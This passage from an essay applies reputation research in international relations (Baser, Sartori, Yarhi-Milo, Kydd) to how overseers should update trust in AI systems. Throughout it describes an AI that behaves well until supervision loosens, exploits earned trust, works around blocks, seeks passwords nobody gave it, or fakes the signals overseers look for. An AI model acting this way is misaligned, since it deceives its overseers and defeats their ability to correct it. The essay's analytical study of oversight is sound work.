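So far we have assumed that the system acts out of character at fixed rates, like a machine with a known failure rate. But a government knows that others are watching it and can choose when to live up to its reputation. Baser (2024), in *Reputations and Change in International Relations*, formally models such a government in both conflict and cooperation. In the model, others cannot observe the government's resolve, which may change without their knowledge.

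The audience in this model knows that a state may have changed since it earned its reputation, so it gives a state with a poor reputation some benefit of the doubt. *Essays on the political economy of conflict and cooperation* (Baser, 2020), the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the theory, adds that, for the same reason, the audience also doubts states with good reputations.

A simple calculation shows how fast evidence can go stale. Suppose a government has a 1% chance per period of changing from resolute to irresolute or the other way round, and that it was certainly irresolute when others last saw it tested. If $n$ periods have passed without news, the probability that it is still irresolute is

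$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\times 0.01)^n,$$

which is about 68% after 50 periods. A rival who treats it as certainly weak would be wrong almost a third of the time. A government that was certainly resolute 50 periods ago deserves only 68% confidence too.

A state with a poor reputation can gain a lot by demonstrating resolve or good faith, because its audience is willing to believe that it has changed. A state with a good reputation gains less, because its audience already thinks well of it and will never be entirely sure of it. The AI example shows the same pattern. One more clean period lowers the overseers' suspicion by about two and a half percentage points when it starts at 50%, by about one and a half when it starts at 20%, and not at all when it starts at 1%.

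If a damaged reputation can also be repaired, a state with a good one has a reason to break a promise or avoid a damaging fight, take the benefit, and rebuild its reputation later. In Baser's model, states with better reputations are more tempted to do this, and concern for reputation constrains states with poor reputations the most. This produces a cycle in which a state builds its reputation by demonstrating resolve, has less incentive to keep demonstrating it as its reputation improves, lets its reputation decline, and then has reason to build it again. Baser concludes that reputation does enforce cooperation, but with occasional breaches of trust.

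A state's behaviour can therefore change with its reputation even though its resolve and the stakes stay the same. Observers who look for the cause in the state or the dispute will miss it, because only their own opinion of the state has changed. An overseer investigating a departure could make the same mistake. If the system had recently received more autonomy because of its good record, that trust may have made the departure worthwhile without any change in the system's objectives.

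Baser's thesis tested part of the argument on contracts between governments and foreign investors. It looked at what happened after natural disasters, which suddenly strain a government's finances for reasons unrelated to its reputation. Comparing governments by reputation alone would not work, because untrustworthy governments that imitate trustworthy ones also have good reputations. After matching countries by their prior risk of disaster, Baser found that those with good reputations among investors were more likely to breach contracts following one, as the theory predicts. This support would be weaker if well-regarded countries simply had more foreign contracts to break, or if investors were readier to excuse them.

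*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) also distinguishes having a good reputation from being likely to behave well next. In its model, voters can replace a politician with a newcomer from the same pool. Good politicians always make an effort, while opportunists like holding office and dislike effort, and nobody's type changes. In some equilibria, voters replace an incumbent who they think is more likely to be good than the newcomer. Suppose they think an incumbent has a 60% chance of being good but would certainly shirk if opportunistic. A newcomer has only a 40% chance of being good, but an opportunistic newcomer would work half the time to build a reputation. Voters then expect effort from the incumbent with probability 60% and from the newcomer with probability 70%, so they choose the newcomer.

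All this assumes an actor that wants something from its observers' trust and has some idea how much they trust it. Governments meet both conditions, but an AI system might meet them only in some deployments.

### How much has to persist

The working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016) examines when a reputation can still influence others even though the actor may have changed. In its model, a state, the defender, faces two disputes in succession. In each, a challenger offers it a share of a prize, and the defender accepts or goes to war. Only the defender knows its type, which is either resolute, meaning that it values war highly, or not. Its type stays the same between disputes with probability $\rho$, which lies between 1/2 and 1. If $\rho$ were 1/2, knowing the defender's type in the first dispute would not help predict its type in the second.

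Say the prize is worth 10, and war is worth 2 to an irresolute defender, 8 to a resolute one and nothing to the challenger. In the second dispute, the challenger can offer 2 and keep 8, but a resolute defender will refuse and fight. Or it can offer 8, which either type will accept, and keep 2. If $\mu$ is its probability that the defender is resolute, the low offer is better when

$$8(1-\mu) > 2, \quad\text{which means}\quad \mu < 0.75.$$

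Suppose now that the defender fought in the first dispute and so proved it was resolute. The challenger's $\mu$ then equals $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the challenger thinks better of the defender than it might have, but still makes the low offer. If $\rho$ is 0.8, it makes the high offer. Sartori calls the reputation "consequential" only in the second case, when it changes what the challenger does.

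In this game, a defender that is still resolute in the second dispute gains nothing from its reputation, because it receives 8 whether it accepts the generous offer or fights. A defender that has lost its resolve by then does gain, receiving 8 instead of 2. Resolute states therefore fight partly as insurance against becoming weaker later. Sartori notes that the result is this extreme only because of how the bargaining works, but expects reputations to be worth at least as much to weakened states as to resolute ones under many other arrangements.

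More persistent resolve can make reputations less likely to form. An irresolute defender that accepts a low offer in the first dispute reveals its weakness. If that weakness is likely to last, revealing it does more harm, so the challenger has to raise the offer to compensate. When resolve is very persistent, the compensation needed is so large that the challenger instead makes an offer that resolute and irresolute defenders alike accept, and learns nothing. Reputations are therefore most likely to matter when resolve is moderately persistent. Expecting a much larger dispute later can also keep reputations from forming, because a weak state then values its reputation too much to give it up. Sartori suggests that if American leaders expected crises in Europe when they fought in Korea, fighting there was unlikely to earn them a reputation for resolve.

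Sartori's $\rho$ covers differences between situations as well as changes over time. Britain had a reputation for caring little about the Falkland Islands, but it went to war to recover them. It could have done so without any general change of character. Similarly, when overseers move an AI agent from writing code to operating live websites, its coding record may not predict how it will behave there, even if nobody has changed the model.

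Economists have found a similar threshold in much longer games. *Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) models a firm that operates in many markets, in each of which a competitor decides whether to enter. The firm is either tough and always fights entry, or weak and would rather accommodate it. Its type switches at random. Below a certain level of persistence in its type, the firm cannot sustain any reputation for toughness. Above that level, periods in which competitors stay out alternate with periods in which they enter. The firm has to renew its reputation from time to time, which it would not need to do if its type were fixed.

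Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, reach a more optimistic result for the player with the reputation. In their game, somebody else may secretly replace that player at random. If replacements are rare, the player is patient enough and the range of possible types is rich enough, the player can expect to do almost as well as if it could publicly commit to its best strategy. This holds after every possible history, however bad. Because a replacement is always possible, observers can never entirely rule out that they now face a committed player, so even a player with a ruined reputation can rebuild it.

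Wiseman's firm, by contrast, can do worse than that no matter how patient it is. The two results are compatible because Wiseman holds the chance of a change fixed, while Ekmekci and colleagues let changes become rarer as the player becomes more patient. In both, observers give less weight to past behavior because the player may have changed, which makes a good reputation less secure and a bad one less permanent.

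### A system that waits for an opening

The third assumption returns to a fixed type, but the untrustworthy system now behaves perfectly until it sees an opening, like Sobel's enemy. Suppose there was no opening in the first 100 periods, perhaps because somebody was checking everything the system did. An untrustworthy system was then certain to produce a clean record, while a trustworthy one, which occasionally makes mistakes, had only a 90.5% chance of doing so. The clean record is therefore very slight evidence against the system, and raises the probability that it is untrustworthy from 1% to 1.1%.

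The overseers then move the system to less closely supervised work, in which an untrustworthy system would find and take an opening in 10% of periods. If a departure comes immediately, the odds that the system is untrustworthy rise from about 0.0112 to 1.12, a probability of 53%. If an untrustworthy system would certainly have taken that opening, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 instead of 100, and the probability is 92%.

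The calculation also applies to a system that isn't deliberately waiting for anything. If the system tends to work around whatever stops it from finishing a task, overseers will not see this tendency in a hundred tasks without obstacles.

The three assumptions compare as follows:

| Assumption about the type | After 100 clean periods | After one departure | After two in a row | After one departure and 50 clean periods |
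|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.00002% |
| May change unseen | 1.0% | 50% | 99% | 1.6% |
| Waits for an opening | 1.1% | 53% | 99% | 54% |

In the last column, the overseers respond to the departure by tightening supervision again, so a waiting system finds no further openings. The two assumptions looked almost identical after one departure, but they now differ greatly. Good behaviour under renewed supervision is reassuring if the system may have changed, but it gives no reassurance if the system was waiting.

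Overseers will seldom be sure which assumption is right. Suppose they split the 1% prior, giving 0.9% to an untrustworthy system that departs at the steady rate of 10% and 0.1% to one that waits. The 100 clean periods practically eliminate the first possibility but leave the second untouched. After a departure in the new setting, the probability of untrustworthiness is about 10%, more than 3,000 times what it would be if waiting were impossible. This result depends almost entirely on a possibility that the record could not test and that the overseers considered unlikely to begin with. A long clean record is strong evidence against untrustworthy systems that would have misbehaved by now, so an untrustworthy system that departs after such a record is more likely to be one that waited.

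### Fixed weights, memory and retraining

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. If nobody alters them and the system keeps nothing from one session to the next, its tendencies on a given kind of input stay the same. The fixed-type assumption is then about right for further work of the kind the record covers, and the record's value doesn't level off as it grows. But a model with fixed weights can still behave differently when it sees an opening, and fixed weights don't make its record in one kind of work valid for another. The reassuring 0.003% applies only if the clean periods included opportunities like the one the system took. Relying on that figure also requires overseers to confirm that the weights haven't changed, which may be difficult if they use the model through a developer's service.

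A system with memory fits the model with unseen change more closely. Its notes from earlier sessions affect what it does later, so its behaviour can drift while its weights stay the same. Overseers should then rely mainly on its recent record. They may also be able to read the notes, or erase them and return the system to a state whose record they know. Memory also makes Baser's argument more relevant. A system that remembers its successes, and the freedom it received for them, has some evidence of how much its overseers trust it. One that starts afresh each time can get such evidence only from its instructions and surroundings.

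Retraining can change a system all at once, usually at a known date, so a steady switching rate describes it badly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that retraining has made a previously trustworthy system untrustworthy, and that its type is fixed from then on. The probability that the system is untrustworthy is then at least 1%, however long its earlier record, and a departure in the first period after retraining raises it to about 50%. If 50 clean periods come first, the same departure raises it to only about 0.5%, provided that an untrustworthy version would not have held back during those periods. A lighter update might justify a probability of change well below 1%, in which case more of the old record would still count. Overseers who don't know that the system has been updated can't make this adjustment and will keep counting clean periods that belong to an earlier version.

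## How governments have read leaders who broke with their past

The formal models assume that observers learn from an actor's past behavior. Political scientists disagree about whether governments do this when they judge each other's resolve. They have studied the question using diplomatic archives and statistics on almost two centuries of disputes.

### Do past actions matter?

Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), used a series of crises before the First World War to test deterrence theory, which predicts that a state that backs down will look weak in the next crisis. Drawing on social psychology, Mercer argued that observers attribute acts they dislike to the actor's character and acts they welcome to its circumstances. They therefore see a rival that stands firm as stubborn by nature, but assume that one that gives way had little choice. On this account, a rival can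 earn a reputation for resolve but hardly ever one for weakness, so a government gains nothing by fighting to avoid looking weak to its enemies. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes a later summary in which Mercer adds the Korean War. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, was certain in 1950 that his country's credibility was at stake, but Mercer thinks leaders' worries of this kind were often mistaken.

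An AI system's departures are unwelcome by definition. Overseers with the habit Mercer describes would treat each departure as evidence of the system's character and attribute each clean run to the test or the supervision. Taken to the extreme, this is inconsistent, because if a departure raises their suspicion, a clean run should lower it, even if only slightly.

Some observers don't fit Mercer's rule. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) examines how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s on. The militants' biases kept them from crediting either power with resolve even when it stood firm, although they did not want it to stand firm.

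In *The Credibility of Power*, Press studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. He found that they did not judge the two countries' credibility by their history of keeping commitments. This is evidence against the idea that retreats destroy credibility, which would have led German leaders to cite the earlier British and French ones. Press argues that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to.

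Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that the sceptics have looked for evidence in the wrong place. A government infers what a rival cares about partly from the rival's past actions, but its officials may then say only that the rival has little interest in the matter, without mentioning those actions. A crisis also produces a lot of new information, so past actions should matter most beforehand, when a government is deciding whether to start one. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

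Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined who starts disputes, using a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had challenged the other. In their main measure, a country got a bad reputation by yielding in a dispute without using force. Its score was 1 the following year and then fell by 0.1 a year to 0, because resolve changes and old evidence becomes less useful. They controlled for power, democracy, distance, alliances and the number of disputes the country had recently been in, since a quarrelsome country has more chances to yield and attracts more challenges anyway.

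| Comparison | Estimated difference in new challenges |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in the past ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely |

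Yielding over other matters had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect on new territorial challenges, so observers drew a lesson mostly about the kind of issue at stake. The figures also show relative risk. The dataset has only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide, so a country with twice the usual chance of a challenge from a particular rival will still probably not face one.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that the study measures how past disputes ended, not what anyone thought about the loser's willingness to risk war. This is a fair criticism, because whatever made a country yield, such as an unpopular government or an exhausted army, may still be present when the next challenger appears, and the challenger may be responding to that rather than to the country's record. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still find the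 result when they compare each pair of countries only with itself over time. This rules out lasting differences between pairs as the explanation, but not temporary weakness.

Pfundstein Chamberlain also notes that the United States carried out every coercive threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet after the Cold War such threats still failed more often than not. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and resisted anyway. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had already noted in *What American Credibility Myth?* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that Saddam did reason from the American record. He concluded that the United States would not accept heavy casualties because it had withdrawn from Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983, and later from Somalia. The United States had a reputation for starting fights as well as one for not enduring them, and Saddam resisted because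 of the latter.

Gregory Miller found more forgiveness in alliances, where states with a history of reliability seldom lose allies after one failure. Allies would react this way if they saw reliability as a fairly lasting trait and had already seen plenty of it. But an ally would also stay if it had no better option, so staying does not prove that it still trusts its partner. Similarly, a company might keep using an AI agent after an incident because it has no replacement.

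### Who looks at what

Statistics can show that other governments act differently after a country yields, but not which officials changed their minds or why. To find out, Yarhi-Milo used archives to study three cases in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). The research covered interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 documents. Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, presents the same cases in brief.

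Yarhi-Milo compared three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. In the first, they look for actions that require the adversary to sacrifice something, as signalling models recommend. In the second, they watch the growth of its armed forces. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own *selective attention thesis*, holds that political leaders and intelligence services attend to different evidence. Leaders notice evidence that fits their expectations and their theories of how such adversaries behave. They are also swayed by vivid evidence, above all their own meetings with the other side's leaders, even when the other side sacrificed nothing to provide it. Intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's weapons.

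The article sorts beliefs about an adversary into three kinds. An *expansionist* state is determined to extend its power, an *opportunistic* one would like more but will not sacrifice much to get it, and a *status quo* state wants to keep what it has.

### Hitler, 1933 to 1939

After Germany left the League of Nations in 1933, most British ministers and officials thought Germany wanted limited changes to its borders and some colonies back. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was more alarmed from the start. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler would soon try to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. He based this on Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and teaching, and the militarisation of German society. Much of this evidence was talk, which the signalling models treat as nearly worthless. But a good deal of it was aimed at Germans, so it was not simply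 a performance to reassure the British.

Hitler then broke with his past several times. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, decided that Germany could no longer be trusted to keep its treaties. Neville Chamberlain, then a Cabinet colleague, did not change his view that year, or as prime minister in March 1938, when Germany absorbed Austria. He told colleagues that Hitler's policy was to bring all Germans into the Reich and leave other nationalities out, and that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would not fit this policy.

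Chamberlain's steady view of Hitler was partly sound, though it looks foolish now. A leader who wanted only to unite the Germans would have sent troops into the Rhineland, taken Austria and demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. So would a leader who meant to dominate Europe and was starting with the easy parts. The choice of targets therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hitler's broken promises were better evidence, and some members of the Cabinet said so, but Chamberlain gave more weight to his three meetings with Hitler. In September 1938 he wrote to his sister that he had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

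Lord Halifax, Eden's successor, changed his mind that month because Hitler was conceding nothing and dictating terms as if he had won a war. During the winter, intelligence that Hitler was considering an attack in the west made most of the Cabinet doubt that his aims were limited. Chamberlain preferred the reports of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, who as late as 9 March 1939 thought Hitler as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. Less than a week later, German troops occupied the Czech lands.

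This departure was different in kind because, as Halifax observed, Germany had for the first time used its shock tactics to dominate people who were not German. Chamberlain had said Hitler's policy ruled this out. On 18 March he told the Cabinet that no Nazi assurance could be relied on. Hitler had also broken his word to Chamberlain personally, and Yarhi-Milo thinks the humiliation contributed to Chamberlain's change of view.

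When the military chiefs of staff discussed German intentions, they relied on different evidence, the pace of rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo is cautious about this part of the case because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job, and the chiefs may have counted weapons only because that was their own job.

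Other scholars doubt that British leaders were deceived. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that these leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected war in the end, and made concessions to gain time for rearmament. *New Perspectives on Appeasement*, a review of the historical research, reports that the opening of the British archives in the late 1960s had already led historians to revise the traditional picture substantially. Chamberlain's letter to his sister is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was only playing for time, since he had no obvious reason to mislead her. Ripsman and Levy may well be right about some of his colleagues. The policy alone can't show whether leaders were deceived, because a trusting government and a suspicious but unready one might both have made the same concessions.

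### Carter and Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 hoping for better relations with the Soviet Union. He and his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviets were opportunistic at worst. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was warier. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia against Somalia in early 1978, Brzezinski saw signs of a larger plan, while Vance saw an attempt to exploit an opportunity, within the limits of acceptable competition. Carter grew more distrustful, but his view stayed closer to Vance's. In February 1978 Brzezinski gave him a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of Soviet military strength.

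In 1979, reports that the Soviet Union had placed a combat brigade in Cuba caused near panic in Washington, which subsided when officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962. Overseers of AI can also mistake old behaviour for new when they start searching old logs or install a better monitor, so they should check whether a system has changed before asking why.

The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was the first time the Soviet Union had used its own forces outside the Warsaw Pact, its alliance in Eastern Europe, to restore a friendly regime. Carter said that nothing else during his time in office had changed his opinion of Soviet goals so dramatically. He now thought the Soviet Union was expansionist, as Brzezinski already did, and warned that neighbouring countries might be next. Vance called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. He saw no long-term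 Soviet ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan, and still held that view long afterwards.

The invasion of Afghanistan moved Carter partly because of its scale and partly because he took it personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna in June 1979 and believed they had reached a frank understanding. Brezhnev then justified the invasion by saying that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. An official who had never met Brezhnev would have had the same evidence about Soviet goals but would not have felt betrayed.

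American intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but for different reasons. The stronger and more confident an agency thought Soviet forces were, the more aggression it expected. The agencies hardly mentioned the Soviet actions that Carter's advisers were arguing over. Yarhi-Milo also found that they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then inferred intentions from those estimates, so they were partly counting their own assumptions as evidence.

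Later events do not show whether Carter or Vance was right. Soviet troops never went on to invade Iran or Pakistan, which fits Vance's reading. But Carter responded by raising the defence budget and warning against interference with American interests in the Middle East, and if this deterred a further advance, the outcome fits his reading equally well. Overseers who restrict an AI system after it acts out of character create the same difficulty, because if it then behaves well, they cannot tell whether the restrictions are the reason.

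### Reagan and Gorbachev

In the third case, the leader changed for the better. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. At the end of 1985, after his first meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev, he still thought the new Soviet leader was pursuing traditional Soviet goals. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In 1988 he began withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections, an independent judiciary and freedom of speech. By the end of May 1988, Reagan was saying that the phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

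Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, revised their views of Gorbachev gradually during 1987 and decisively in 1988. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan impressed them because it broke the principle that the Soviet Union never let go of a country it controlled. But Reagan also gave great weight to evidence that was easier for Gorbachev to produce. He held four summits with Gorbachev, came to like him, and cited his own impressions as reasons to trust him. He had also given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was struck when some of them began to receive exit permits.

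Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until late 1987, was not persuaded by any of this. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". He judged Gorbachev by the Soviet leader's commitment to communism, which he was still citing in 2002. He also had much less contact with the Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz did. Both facts fit the thesis, but we cannot tell from his case whether his focus on communism or his limited contact mattered more.

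The intelligence agencies were slow too. In late 1987 they described Gorbachev's accommodating posture as a clever way of pursuing the old aims, and they did not revise their estimate of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Even in November 1989, five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Their suspicion had some basis, since a patient enemy of the kind Sobel describes would make concessions to win trust. But an analyst who can explain every concession this way has given each a likelihood ratio of 1, and needs to say what a sincere Gorbachev would have done differently.

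The missile treaty shows how much a signal's cost depends on how the observer measures it. Kydd reads the treaty as a costly signal that a hostile Soviet Union would probably not have sent. The intelligence agencies believed it left the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war intact, so by their measure Gorbachev had given up very little.

### Judging the judges

Vansittart was right about Hitler, and Weinberger appears to have been wrong about Gorbachev, yet both started with the most pessimistic view in their government and saw later events as confirming it. Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their personal impressions of the other leader, which worked well for Reagan and disastrously for Chamberlain. Anyone who judges these four by outcomes will recommend suspicion based on the 1930s and personal diplomacy based on the 1980s, and will learn little about which way of reading evidence works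 better in general.

Yarhi-Milo leaves aside judging whether the observers were correct. That would require knowing what the German and Soviet leaders intended at the time, and outcomes are an unreliable guide to intentions. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, for example, but Gorbachev had not set out to dissolve it.

The archives are good evidence of how officials updated their beliefs, but they have limits. Officials often write memoranda to win an argument, as Brzezinski sometimes did in his memoranda to Carter, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that persuaded them. All three cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals. The officials also started from different beliefs, which makes bias hard to prove. Vance and Brzezinski could both have followed Bayes' rule and still disagreed about Afghanistan. To show that one of them reasoned badly, a researcher would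 need to compare people with the same starting beliefs and the same evidence, which isn't possible with historical cases.

Overseers of AI are likely to divide much as these governments did. Engineers who work with a model daily form a vivid impression of its character, and others may defer to them. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under President Carter, recalled giving extra weight to Carter's reading of Brezhnev because Carter had met him and Turner had not. But developers train models to be pleasant to work with, and a model with bad objectives could be as pleasant as one with good ones. A team that measures dangerous capabilities may instead rely too much on test scores and infer intentions from them. Neither group is likely to correct itself by gathering more of the evidence it already prefers.

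Writing predictions down in advance helps with disputes over test results, and it would help here too. Chamberlain did something like this when he said that Hitler's policy excluded taking over other nationalities, and a year later he could see that he had been wrong. Reagan named actions that would show a change in Soviet policy, including leaving Afghanistan, before Gorbachev took them. But naming them openly told a possible deceiver what to fake, and exit permits were much easier to fake than a withdrawal. Overseers can avoid this by not showing their list to the AI system.

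The test also has to come early enough to be useful. In July 1937 Henderson wrote that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain until it went back on the naval agreement the two countries had signed in 1935. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939, six weeks after his troops had entered Prague. Overseers who decide to stop trusting an agent once it destroys important data have chosen a similarly late test. An earlier test would be whether the agent looks for passwords nobody gave it or works around a block on a minor task.

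## Experiments on how observers revise their trust

Experimenters can compare people who have the same starting beliefs and the same evidence, which historical cases don't allow. They can tell all participants how likely a stranger is to be trustworthy, show them the same behaviour and pay them for guessing correctly. Any remaining disagreement comes from how people interpret the evidence.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

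Yoder and Haynes ran their experiment with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at an experimental economics laboratory at Purdue University. The participants played Kydd's two-round game 24 to 43 times, with a new random partner each time. In the second round, two trustworthy players earned $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents each if neither did, while a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. First-round payoffs ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double. Players knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. After seeing the partner's first move, they guessed whether the partner was trustworthy and said how confident they were. They earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

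Cooperation was stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher, as Kydd's theory predicts. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Since about half of all players were trustworthy, these shares correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 1.5 and 5.5. Players' trust accordingly rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes. But few players dared to cooperate at high stakes, so pairs of trustworthy players did best at intermediate stakes.

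They still cooperated much less than the theory predicts. It predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over all levels of trust, such pairs did so just over 40% of the time at the most favourable stakes. Even with high initial trust, the figure peaked at 54%. With low initial trust, they failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes, although at some of those stakes the first move should have identified every trustworthy player. This is evidence against Kydd's optimism about very distrustful states, but not against the mathematics, in which the workable range of stakes narrows as trust falls.

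Some of this caution could have been rational. A player who expects others to defect is better off defecting too, even if the others' pessimism is unfounded. Yoder and Haynes therefore calculated the best first move from how the participants had played. Trustworthy players still defected 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more on average. For example, with high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, cooperating first was worth 91 cents and defecting was worth 65.

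A dislike of risk could explain why the defectors defected, but not why they were worse at guessing their partner's type. Where cooperating was the better choice, trustworthy players who cooperated guessed correctly 79% of the time, and those who defected only 65%. After seeing a partner cooperate, the cooperators' trust rose by 25 percentage points and the defectors' by 19. Both groups knew the starting odds and had money at stake in their guesses, so the defectors were misreading the evidence, perhaps because they overestimated how often an untrustworthy player would cooperate. Practice did not correct this, since behaviour hardly changed between the early and late plays.

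Overseers who begin with little trust could get stuck in a similar way. They may give a system only tasks in which good behaviour reveals almost nothing, and then cite the lack of evidence as a reason to keep it restricted.

### Peace offers from hawks

Kydd's players know nothing about each other's past, but leaders and AI systems usually have a record. In two survey experiments in 2021, researchers asked 4,575 American adults to judge a leader whose gesture either fitted his record or went against it. They read about an imaginary Russian president who closes some of Russia's military bases in the Arctic in 2027. Half read that he was known for preferring military solutions (a hawk), and half that he was known for preferring diplomacy (a dove). They then said whether they thought he wanted peace and whether the United States should close bases in return.

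The researchers also varied how many bases he closed and which country was stronger in the Arctic to begin with:

| Stronger country at the start | Russian bases closed | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | under 3 points |
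| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the leader closed a single base, participants were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. The researchers argue that a hawk who offers peace arouses suspicion because he is acting against type. But participants presumably thought a hawk less likely to want peace to begin with, which would explain the gap more simply. Even if the gesture were equally strong evidence of peaceful intent for both leaders, the hawk would still trail the dove afterwards. Nobody in the experiments read about a leader who made no gesture, so we can't tell from the 31-point gap whether the hawk's offer lowered trust in him, left it unchanged or raised it from a low level.

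The researchers had expected a bigger gesture to narrow the gap in perceived sincerity between hawks and doves, because an insincere leader would be less willing to make it. But when the United States was stronger and Russia closed five bases instead of one, the gap only fell from 31 points to 28. To bring a hawk level with a dove, a gesture would have to be one that an insincere leader would almost never make. Such a leader might still close bases, because they can be reopened.

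The experiments also bear on Press's argument that governments judge each other by power and interests rather than past behaviour. When Russia was stronger and closed one base, the dove still looked far more sincere than the hawk, but participants were almost equally unwilling to respond to either because they did not want the United States to fall further behind. Someone who saw only these policy choices would have concluded that reputation did not matter. In both experiments, reputation affected what participants believed, and the balance of power affected whether they acted on those beliefs. Overseers may likewise restrict two systems equally while trusting one much more, because an error by either would do too much harm.

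An AI system that acts out of character usually does the opposite, following a good record with a bad act. Bayes' rule suggests that people would be slow to condemn a dovish leader who suddenly sent in troops, but these experiments didn't test that case.

### Signals that reassure the people who need it least

The observer's outlook can matter as much as the actor's record. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. They found that the people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to update their beliefs in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed opinion further apart. They attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. They criticise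 standard signalling models for treating a signal's cost as a property of the signal alone, when it also depends on who receives it. Weinberger's response to Gorbachev would fit their account well.

However, observers' beliefs can also diverge without any bias. Suppose one observer gives Iran a 5% chance of being sincere and another gives it 40%, and both think a sincere government is three times as likely to make a concession as an insincere one. If Iran makes a concession, Bayes' rule raises the first observer's estimate to 14% and the second's to 67%, so the gap between them grows from 35 percentage points to 53.

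Further evidence would distinguish these two from people who reason with a motive. Unbiased observers who agree on what the evidence means can diverge at first but converge as it accumulates. After three such concessions, the sceptic would be at 59% and the other observer at 95%, and after five they would be at 93% and 99%. A motivated sceptic who dismissed every concession would stay at 5%.

However, a sceptic is right to stay at 5% if they honestly believe that an insincere Iran would make the same concessions to escape sanctions. Researchers could identify these sceptics by asking people beforehand what they would expect an insincere government to do. If someone said it would refuse inspections, but then dismissed its acceptance of inspections as a trick, motivated reasoning would be the more likely explanation.

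People also differ over which acts damage a reputation. Other survey experiments have found that hawks worry about the damage from inconsistency, while doves worry just as much about belligerence. Similarly, some people in a company might lose trust in an AI agent that abandons a task it completed the day before, while others might lose trust in one that pushes past an obstacle to finish.

### Conduct in one kind of situation, expectations in another

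Observers often have to predict an actor's behaviour in one area from its behaviour in another. In August 1981, President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. This was a labour dispute, but his national security adviser called it Reagan's first foreign policy decision, and there is some evidence that it impressed Soviet officials.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, expect such a choice to affect a leader's reputation abroad only if its costs resemble those of war and it matters enough at home. In their formal model, great importance can make up for weak similarity, but if either falls below a minimum level, observers learn nothing, however high the other is.

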